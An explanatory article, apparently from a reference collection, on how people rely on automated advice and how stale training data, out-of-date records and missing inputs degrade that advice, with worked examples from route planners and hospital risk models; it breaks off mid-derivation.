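# Relying on automated advice when its data is out of date or incomplete

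## What reliance on a model's advice means, and how its data can fall short

Automated advice is a recommendation that a computer system works out from data, for a person who then decides what to do. The system may be a statistical tool that estimates one thing, such as the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, or a language-model assistant that answers questions on almost any subject. Both base their recommendations on information gathered earlier, which is often out of date, incomplete, or both. Psychologists and engineers were studying how far people should rely on such advice decades before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

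Route planners are a familiar example. In July 2026, construction had closed Commercial Street in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and drivers had to take a detour. Some navigation apps were still routing them onto the closed street, according to WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026). A driver who gets that instruction can follow it, qualify it, check it, or override it. Qualifying it means acting on it in part or with a safeguard, such as heading that way but staying on streets she can get out of. Checking it means getting fresh information first, perhaps from a local traffic bulletin. Overriding it means taking the detour. None of these is right in every case. Checking takes time that an ambulance driver may not have, and a driver who overrides the planner loses the benefit of whatever it had right about traffic on the detour.

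### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, which an observer can record. It differs from trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person could lose something.

Trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together, but loosely. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes the opposite case, in which a person thinks little of a system but has to rely on it. Workload and risk also affect what people do, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that the link between people's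 trust ratings and their behaviour varies widely in strength. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A notice that the data are old could therefore change what people think of a recommendation without changing their decisions.

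"Calibration" has two easily confused meanings here. Model calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. For example, if a forecast is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days it gives a 70% chance of rain. An analyst can check this from the forecasts and the weather alone. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an advisor and the advisor's reliability, case by case, so measuring it also requires facts about the person. People may ignore a well-calibrated forecast. Heavy use of a system also doesn't show that trust in it is well calibrated. Rehman (2026) observes in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that badly calibrated trust can produce high reliance too.

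### Too much reliance and too little

Appropriate reliance means giving advice as much weight as the information available at the time justifies. Over-reliance means giving it more, and under-reliance means giving it less. Lee and See give examples of both from before machine learning was common. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

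The words "at the time" matter a good deal when data is old. Raees and Papangelis describe a simpler usage, common in experiments, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. That works well enough in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answers. But suppose a driver follows her planner towards a bridge that closed five minutes ago, with no sign or bulletin to warn her. The simpler usage would count this as over-reliance, although she had no reason to reject the advice. Another driver who passes two barriers because his screen shows a clear road has over-relied, even if he is lucky and the crew has just reopened it.

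People can over-rely on a machine through automation bias, which means accepting its output without enough scrutiny. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available, as the neighbour at the barriers does. People can also over-rely without automation bias, if they examine the advice carefully but misjudge it.

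Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which someone sees an algorithm err and then rejects its advice, including advice that is better than their own judgment. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, published in 2003, that show this pattern. People who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, but after some experience with it they tended to neglect it, even where it outperformed them. The neglect disappeared when the experimenters gave them continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own. Losing trust after an error is not always aversion, though. A driver whose planner wrongly sent her to Commercial Street on Monday has good reason to doubt its advice about that street on Tuesday, but much less reason to stop using it across town.

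### Where data can be old

Data age is the time since a person or sensor last observed the fact behind a record. The date on the record may not show this. If a road crew notes a closure on Monday and a clerk types it in on Friday, the record may be dated Friday even though the information is from Monday. Data are stale when they are old enough that the world may have changed in a way that matters to the decision. How old that is depends on the fact and how it is used. For example, a week-old record of a street's name is nearly always fine, but a crash record of the same age is useless to a driver.

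The data a model was trained on can be out of date. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within a month, and the model was trained on admissions from the years before the hospital opened a follow-up clinic. Even if today's patient has a complete and current file, the model will still apply a pattern from a time when nobody phoned patients after discharge.

The problem can also be in the data about the particular case, as it is with road alerts. Drivers on Google Maps can report a crash or an object on the road, and the app then asks other users to confirm it. Normally a report that nobody confirms expires. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that this stopped working in some areas, including Chicago, in October 2026, and alerts stayed live for hours or even days. The expiry rule is a crude way to handle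 old data, since it treats a lack of confirmation as a sign that the road is clear, but without it the map fills with hazards that are no longer there.

Official closures pass through more steps before they reach a navigation app. In *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*, Mitchell describes one way this happens. Public agencies enter closures in mapping software made by Esri, which can now pass them on to the two apps. More than 100 communities contribute. A delay at any step can send drivers toward a closed road, however good the app's route-finding is.

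A record that has gone out of date is different from one that was wrong from the start, but a driver may be unable to tell which she has. In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road instead. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that people in three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes. Loupia attributes the error to a bug and a faulty report, so the road may never have been closed. Current information about the road would have exposed the mistake in either case.

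Finally, the rule or category that the system applies can be out of date while everything else is current. For example, a benefits calculator might compare an applicant's payslip from this month with last year's income limit and give her the wrong answer, even though the payslip and the arithmetic are correct. The error is hard to catch because she would naturally check her own details, which are right.

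### Where data can be incomplete

A missing input is a value that the model was built to use but does not have in a particular case. For example, a tool that recommends drug doses may need a measurement of kidney function that nobody has yet taken for a newly arrived patient. Some software stops when this happens, while other software fills in a typical value and continues. Unless the screen marks the substitution, the user cannot tell from the displayed dose that it was not based on a real measurement.

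An unobserved factor is something relevant that the model was never built to use. The hospital's model of returning patients might have no variable for whether anyone at home can help the patient wash and take her pills, so the user would see no blank field to show that this information is missing. To find the gap, the user has to work out what matters to the case and then check whether the model's inputs include it.

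The quality of a language-model assistant's advice depends a great deal on context that the user may not supply. For example, someone might ask which painkiller to take for a sore back without mentioning that he is on a blood thinner, because he doesn't realize it matters. The assistant could have taken the blood thinner into account if he had mentioned it.

Private information is what a decision-maker knows about the case that the model doesn't have, such as the man's prescription or the barrier a driver can see through her windscreen. How the decision-maker can use it depends on the system. The man with the sore back can add a sentence about his prescription and ask again. But if a model has no variable for living alone, a nurse who knows that her patient lives alone can't enter that fact, so she has to qualify or override the model's estimate herself.

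### Muir, Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See

Research on these questions is usually traced to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir on trust and the design of decision aids. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first study to centre explicitly on trust in automation. Muir started from work on trust between people. As Abbass and colleagues summarise it, she defined trust in a machine through three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. To help users reach the right level of trust, she recommended training, explicit figures on the system's competence, and plenty of practice with it. She also recommended letting users set their own standard of acceptable performance and decide which tasks to hand over. When trust is too high or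 too low, she advised finding out which expectation is at fault.

Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's interactions with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of the automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, so most of the alarms are false and people stop paying attention to them. Wong and colleagues note that clinicians in hospitals similarly override many medication warnings. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. A manager who installs an advice tool without giving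 staff a way to see how old its records are seems to fit this description.

Misuse and disuse describe people's behavior. Lee and See used calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well the trust behind that behavior matches the machine's capabilities. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, the user's trust barely changes even if the system goes from excellent to mediocre. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A driver with high functional specificity trusts her route planner's distances but doubts its road closures. If she also has high temporal specificity, her trust drops when she enters an area where closures are reported late and recovers when she leaves it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses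 the same terms for AI coding assistants.

### Why one level of trust cannot fit every case

Suppose a route planner gives advice on 1,000 trips. On 900 of them its road data are minutes old, and it picks a good route 99% of the time, or 891 times. On the other 100 the data are a week old, and it picks a good route 60 times. Overall it is right on 951 trips, or about 95%. A driver who expects it to be right 95% of the time is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it slightly too little when the data are fresh and far too much when they are old. The planner's own confidence estimates can have the same problem. If it reported 95% confidence in every route, it would pass a calibration test over all 1,000 trips but overstate its accuracy by 35 percentage points on the trips with old data.

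Suppose the driver knows the area well enough to choose a good route unaided 80% of the time, however old the planner's data is. She does well on 951 trips if she always follows the planner and on 800 if she always overrides it. If she follows it when the data is fresh and chooses her own route when the data is old, she does well on 971 trips (891 plus 80), which she could not achieve just by changing how much she trusts the planner overall. The gain over always following is only 20 trips in 1,000, but it halves her failures on the trips with old data, from 40 to 20.

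People's trust does not naturally work like this. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it after each of 60 trials. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set it out, the model of trust that came from the experiment was:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, F marks a fault, the A terms are weights, the φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and a is random noise. In this model, trust changes gradually with experience. The model has no term for the quality of the data behind the next recommendation, which can change completely from one trip to the next while the user's experience stays the same.

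In experiments on another simulated plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Similarly, a driver who encounters a reported closure that isn't there might begin to doubt the planner's arrival times as well. The study also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which is risky when data can go out of date without any visible change.

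*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a framework that treats inappropriate trust as a temporary failure, in a particular context, to understand when the aid does well or badly. This fits the driver in the case of the 1,000 trips better than saying she generally trusts the aid too much or too little. She has to tell the 100 trips from the 900, and the route on her screen may look the same whether the road report behind it is two minutes old or a week old.

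## How the age of data lowers the reliability of advice

A driver who knows that a road report is a week old still has to decide how far to trust it. That depends on how likely the road is to have changed since it was last checked.

### How a single record goes out of date

Suppose a city keeps a register of vacant buildings, and a computer tool uses it to advise fire crews on which buildings to search first. When an inspector records a building as vacant, the entry is 99% likely to be right. Each year people move into 3% of the vacant buildings. A year after the inspection, the chance that the entry is still right is 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%. After ten years it is 0.99 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 73%, ignoring buildings that empty again. A tool that treats ten-year-old entries as certain will be wrong about roughly 27 of every 100 buildings with entries that old.

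More generally, if a fact changes at a constant rate r per year, the chance that it still holds after a years is exp(−ra), where exp is the exponential function. When few records change, r is close to the yearly share that do (3% a year gives an r of about 0.0305). Multiplying by the chance that the record was right on the day of entry gives its reliability now. The answer depends heavily on r, as these invented rates show for three facts about a building, each 99% likely to be right at entry:

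| Fact | Share that change each year | Right after 1 year | Right after 10 years | Age at which reliability reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of storeys | 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95 years |
| Whether it is vacant | 3% | 96% | 73% | 3 years |
| Name of the tenant | 20% | 79% | 11% | 5 months |

No single age limit suits vacancy, storey counts and tenants' names. If the city wanted entries at least 90% reliable, deleting everything older than three years would be about right for vacancy. But it would also delete storey counts that would have stayed reliable for decades and keep tenants' names that were right only about half the time.

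In practice, r is hard to find. A city could re-inspect a sample of old entries and count how many are out of date. *A Fuzzy Metric for Currency* (2014) calls the result the decline rate, the average percentage of values that become outdated in a given period. Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier designed a procedure for turning such information into probabilities for customer records (*A Procedure to Develop Metrics for Currency and Its Application in CRM*). *Chronofy* (2026) fitted separate decay rates to different kinds of political event. The best rate for events in which one party reduced its relations with another was 0.6, twice the rate for public statements.

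The formula also assumes the rate is constant, which is often false. A lease may run out on a known date, and a new railway station may fill a district of empty buildings within a year. And if buildings can empty again, reliability doesn't fall to zero. If 1% of occupied buildings become vacant each year and 3% of vacant ones fill up, a quarter of the buildings will be vacant in the long run, and a very old "vacant" entry will be right about a quarter of the time. By then the entry is no more informative than the citywide vacancy rate.

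### Old measurements

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose an emergency department has 80 patients on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a nurse counted 100 patients six hours ago. If the correlation between counts six hours apart is 0.5, the best estimate of the number there now is

average + correlation × (old reading − average) = 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90

If the correlation halves every six hours, it will be about 0.06 after a day, and the best estimate from a day-old count of 100 will be about 81. The old reading has almost stopped mattering. (This is the best estimate that a straight-line formula can give, and it assumes that the department's average and spread stay the same.)

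Software that feeds the old count straight into a model in effect treats it as having a correlation of 1 with the current count. This can be worse than having no count at all. Always guessing 80 would give a typical error of 10 patients. Taking a six-hour-old count at face value would do no better, and with a day-old count the typical error would be nearly 14. Properly adjusted for its age, the six-hour-old count reduces the error to 8.7. An old reading can therefore be useful, but only if its age and how fast the quantity changes are known to the user or available to the software.

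*Age of Information*, a survey of engineering research by Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), shows that the error from using old data grows differently in stable and unstable systems. It rises towards a ceiling in a stable system, as it does in the emergency department, but grows exponentially with the data's age in an unstable one. The early stage of an outbreak is probably closer to the unstable case, since a small error in last week's case count can become a large one today.

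### Age of information

Engineers who work on networks of sensors have a standard measure of staleness, the age of information. At time t it is

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the time at which the source generated the freshest update that has arrived. It grows by one second every second. When a new update arrives it drops, but only to the age of that update, which may have spent some time on the way. It therefore measures data age in the sense used here, and a late entry date doesn't disguise it.

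One early result was that sending updates more often can make information older. Suppose a clerk enters reports about a road in the order they arrive. The reports arrive at random, and the time she takes to enter each one also varies randomly, averaging one day. Under the formula that Yates and colleagues give for this kind of queue, the average age of the information is lowest, at 3.5 days, when she is busy 53% of the time. If reports arrive so often that she is busy 90% of the time, the average age rises to about 10 days because new reports wait behind old ones. It is about 11 days if she is busy only 10% of the time, because reports are too rare. The simplest remedy when she is busy 90% of the time is to abandon the report she is entering whenever a newer one arrives, which would lower the average age to about 2 days.

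Age alone can be enough to judge how much an old update is worth, but only under certain conditions. Yates and colleagues describe a result for processes whose future depends only on their present state. If the timing of updates is independent of what the process is doing, the last update never becomes more informative about the present as it ages. This result no longer holds if someone sends an update whenever something changes. For example, if every new occupant has to register and nearly all do, a ten-year-old "vacant" entry is good evidence that nobody has moved in. The same entry may be worth very little in a city that relies on occasional inspections.

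Age of information also does not depend on whether anything has changed. If a building was recorded as empty at its last inspection ten years ago and has stood empty ever since, the entry has an information age of ten years but is still correct. *Average Age of Changed Information in the Internet of Things* (2020) makes this criticism and proposes a measure that reflects changes in content as well as the passage of time. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) multiplies a penalty for elapsed time by a penalty for the gap between the true and recorded values, so the result is zero while the record is right. This measure is closer to what a decision-maker cares about, but she cannot calculate it when she needs advice because she would have to know the true value. She can instead use the age together with a rate of change. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*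 (2026) treats age this way in economics, using it to determine how an agent's last observation translates into a range of predictions about the present.

### How the world moves away from the training data

A model's training data can also go out of date. The hospital model, for example, learned to predict which patients return within a month, but its training data came from before the follow-up clinic opened. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now given. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes three kinds: a change in the inputs (covariate shift), a change in how often each outcome occurs (label shift), and a change in the link between inputs and outcomes (concept drift).

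The hospital model can illustrate all three. Suppose that in the years its training data covers, 200 of every 1,000 patients had heart failure. Of these, 30% returned, compared with 10% of the others, for a total of 140 patients. The model has learned both percentages.

Suppose first that only the inputs change, and 400 of every 1,000 patients the hospital admits now have heart failure. More patients will return (180 instead of 140), but the model's estimate for each patient will still be right. A change in inputs does harm mainly when it brings in kinds of patients that were rare in the model's training data.

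Suppose instead that a virus doubles the share of patients who return, to 28%, but the mix of returning patients stays the same. The true risk rises to about 51% for heart-failure patients and 21% for the rest. The model still gives 30% and 10%, so it ranks the two groups correctly but badly underestimates their risk.

In the third case, the follow-up clinic opens and phones heart-failure patients, and their rate of return falls from 30% to 12% while nothing else changes. The model still predicts that 60 of the 200 heart-failure patients will return, but only 24 do. If the hospital sends nurses to the 200 patients with the highest predicted risk, they will visit people who are now hardly more likely to return than anyone else.

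Real changes usually combine these kinds, and their combined effect on a model can be milder than the individual changes suggest. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between earlier and later years. Yet a model tested on later patients still ranked them well by risk of death. It mainly overestimated deaths across the board, which a statistician can fix by re-estimating the baseline risk. The paper attributes this mild effect to changes that partly cancelled out.

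### How quickly models have decayed in practice

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests of how models perform as their training data ages. They chose 32 datasets without abrupt changes, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and trained four common types of model on each. For each of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments in which a model learned from a year of data and then made predictions after a random delay. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the pairings.

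That figure measures how often decay occurred, not how severe it was, and the patterns varied a great deal. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed reasonable but the spread of errors grew, which an average would have hidden. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simpler regression model stayed accurate throughout. An expiry date that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another that uses the same data.

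As their data ages, hospital risk models usually lose calibration first, meaning that their predicted risks no longer match actual outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, almost three times the actual rate. The model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones showed no steady decline.

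The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury that Davis and colleagues built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on patients up to 2012. The score stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which compared seven methods on veterans' admissions, found less calibration drift in random forests and neural networks than in regression models.

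Models do not always get worse over a few years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for three conditions at two German hospitals on patients from later years, including the COVID-19 period. The AUROC did not change significantly at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shifts made no detectable difference to how useful the models were for decisions.

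The most detailed recent evidence from systems in daily use is less reassuring. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares their performance before deployment, in the first six months after it, and later. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones too low.

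| System | AUROC: before, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Apart from any change in the average, a slope of 0.71 would mean that a stated risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 83%, and a stated risk of 10% to about 17%. For the deterioration and sepsis systems, the slope dropped noticeably in the first six months while the AUROC barely moved, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late.

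Kopanitsa also found that the decline had little to do with changes in patients' age and other demographics. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing and, in three of the four systems, when data took longer to arrive. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. These associations come from one organisation and don't prove the cause, but they suggest that some of what looks like model ageing is really the result of data about current patients arriving too late.

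Models lose accuracy with age much faster in some settings than in others. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data did only slightly worse than the one trained on 2017 data (an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.878), and the best model (0.881) used data from 2013. By contrast, *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, so by the end it ranked questions slightly worse than chance. Retraining every quarter restored most of its accuracy.

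*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual metrics can't separate a model being out of date from later data being harder to predict, which may also make a brand-new model do worse. The Hong Kong study avoids this problem because it tested every model on the same patients. The forum study largely avoids it, since a retrained model did better in the same weeks. Kopanitsa's study has no freshly trained model for comparison, so some of the fall in AUROC could be due to harder cases.

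Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, also compared an old model with a regularly updated one. On news articles from later months, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, was 30% higher. They then tried to make models last longer without new data, for example by averaging past versions or projecting the trend in their parameters. None of these methods consistently beat using the latest version. The models were small by current standards, but the difficulty is general, because past data alone can't show how the world will change. For language models, the decline may also begin before the official knowledge cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

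A model's accuracy at launch may even be a poor guide to its accuracy later. Holzinger and Colletti trained many types of model on data from one period and tested them on later periods, using school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The models that were most accurate on the period they were trained on tended to lose accuracy fastest. This is probably because they relied on fine details, such as hairstyles in the portraits, that were very informative in one period and misleading in the next. Models built on large, general-purpose networks started out less accurate but declined more slowly.

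### Why stated confidence often stays high

Models get worse with age, but their stated confidence often doesn't fall at the same time, so users can't rely on it to reveal the problem. A model calculates its confidence from the input and from parameters fixed in training, and usually neither contains information about whether the learned pattern still holds. In the follow-up clinic example, the model gives heart-failure patients a 30% risk both before and after the clinic opens, because their files look the same. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce high confidence. Many classifiers become more certain as a case gets further from the boundary between two categories, and an unfamiliar case can be far from that boundary without resembling anything in the training data.

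Checking the inputs for changes does not always reveal unreliable advice. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. The inputs and the frequency of the outcome showed no significant change. The model still ranked patients well (AUROC 0.88), but its calibration slope was only 0.58, meaning its stated risks were much too extreme. With so few patients, the check could easily have missed modest changes in the inputs.

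*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early study of how reliable models' confidence estimates are when new data differs from the training data. The researchers trained models on images, text and records of clicks on adverts, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the images, for example by blurring them, using 80 variations in kind and strength. They randomly replaced categories in the advert data to roughly imitate how products and sites come and go over time. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates got worse as the data changed more, whichever method they used. Most of the methods they tried on handwritten digits were confidently wrong when given data unlike anything in training.

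The study also tested a common remedy called temperature scaling. An engineer compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on data it has not seen, then rescales all its scores by a single number so that the two match. This worked well when the new data resembled the old, but the benefit faded as the two diverged. On the advert data it gave worse probabilities than no correction. The best method overall was an ensemble, which trains several models separately and averages their predictions. When the models disagree about an unfamiliar case, the averaged confidence goes down. Five models gave most of the benefit, though ensembles also got worse as the new data diverged from the old.

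*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models were underconfident on familiar images, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Calibration improved when the images were distorted, largely because distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it had in older models, and so offset the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence on familiar images, and with it the margin that had offset the effect of distortion. At the two most severe levels of distortion, every correction method tested on one model, EVA, made its calibration worse than no correction.

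Correcting a model's confidence using clean data may do little to help when the model is later given degraded data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in models that interpret satellite images. For one model under fairly heavy simulated cloud, the gap was 40 percentage points, and it was still 40 points after temperature scaling on clear images. Ensembles reduced the gap, but it remained large.

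Old data can also make a model underconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a worked example in which this happens because the frequency of outcomes changes. The model's accuracy falls only modestly, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from 1 to 15 percentage points. A user who marked down the confidence of every old model would widen the gap in this case.

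Language models' stated confidence can be uninformative too. *Chronofy* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 897 questions about the timing of events in the news. The model answered 49% of them correctly. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.556, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A score based on the age of the passages the model used did no better, at 0.479. One reason may be that the test supplied only passages known to be relevant, which left little variation in how out of date they were.

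## What missing information does to a recommendation

In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, risk estimates were less reliable when more inputs were missing. The harm from a missing value depends largely on why it is missing and what the software puts in its place.

### One patient with an empty field

Suppose a tool predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital after an operation. It starts from the average stay of 10 days, then adjusts separately for the patient's fitness and the result of a blood test. One patient's poor fitness adds a day. She hasn't had the blood test yet, so that field is empty, but the formula needs a number there.

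The software can fill in the missing result in several ways, which statisticians call imputation. It can use the average result, which leaves the prediction at 11 days. It can estimate the result from the rest of her file. If patients as unfit as she is usually have results that add half a day, it will predict 11.5. Or it can use a default that a programmer chose, such as a normal result. If a normal result takes off half a day, it will predict 10.5. With any of these methods, the software may give the prediction the same margin of error as it would for a patient with a full file.

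Data can be missing in a live system because a device may fail to record or transmit a reading, as *missForestPredict* notes. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that estimated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The electronic record calculated the risk while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer supply missing values. The developers therefore built extra models to predict them from other data. The paper presents this as preferable to using an overall average or leaving the input out.

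According to *Missing data and prediction*, developers often fill gaps with zeros or averages because this is easy, but the predictions are often poor when the missing input matters a lot. Developers now routinely use better methods when building a model, but live tools rarely apply them to new cases. The reported accuracy may then come from a more careful procedure than the one that produces the advice. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* therefore recommends that developers plan for missing data at every stage, including the tool's use on new patients.

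### Why the value is missing

Statisticians sort gaps by cause, using a scheme Donald Rubin published in 1976. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory machine breaks down. They are missing at random (a confusing name) when the chance depends only on facts in the record. For example, staff may order the blood test less often for patients under 50, and everyone's age is on file. Data are missing not at random when the chance still depends on the missing value after accounting for the recorded facts. This could happen if staff skip the test for patients who look well, since those patients would tend to have good results.

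Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients would have a good result, which shortens the stay by a day, and the other 500 a poor one, which lengthens it by a day. If a breakdown destroys half the results at random, the effects of the surviving results will average about zero, and so will those of the lost ones. Filling in the average for the lost results makes each affected prediction wrong by a day, but about as many will be too long as too short.

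Suppose instead that staff skip the test for 400 of the patients who would have had good results and 100 of those who would have had poor ones. The recorded results average +0.6 days, and the missing ones would have averaged −0.6 days. A tool that fills in the recorded average will overestimate the stays of untested patients by an average of 1.2 days.

If age explained the whole difference, the tool could remove this bias by using the average for tested patients of the same age. If staff decided whom to test by how well people looked, and no field captures that, the bias would remain. The hospital can't tell from its records which of these happened. It would need the missing results, so it would have to test some of the patients staff normally skip.

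### When a gap is informative

When staff skip a test because a patient looks well, the missing result reflects their judgment of the patient's health. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, helped predict whether the patient would be alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Orders were usually associated with worse survival, but orders for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, were associated with better survival.

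Agniel and colleagues found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the hour, the day of the week and similar facts about the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, and the record gives the time of the test without mentioning their concern.

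A tool that fills a gap with an average discards the fact that the value was missing, which is itself a clue. A model built only from patients with plenty of data has a different problem, because those patients tend to be sicker. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetics and found that patients with severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

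The fact that a value is missing can be a clue, and the usual way to keep it is to give the model an extra input that marks whether the value is missing. The model can then learn, for example, that patients without a cholesterol test tend to be at low risk. This can remove the bias even when data are missing not at random, but only while doctors' habits stay the same.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients. Low-risk patients were more likely to be missing a measurement, partly because of a factor that the data never contained. A model with a missing-value marker had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a model with every measurement, because the marker carried some information about the hidden factor. The model with the marker did worse when Groenwold changed which measurements were missing. When every patient had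 the measurement, it overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average. When half the measurements were missing by chance, its AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Introducing the tool could itself change which data are missing. Groenwold points out that a doctor who learns that cholesterol matters to the prediction may start ordering the test for patients she would previously have skipped. The model's advice then gets worse even though her records are more complete.

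### How a 95% interval comes to cover 83%

Even when a gap is completely random and the filled-in value is right on average, the prediction is less certain than it looks. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the patient awaiting a blood test. Let her stay in days be

Y = 10 + X₁ + X₂ + ε

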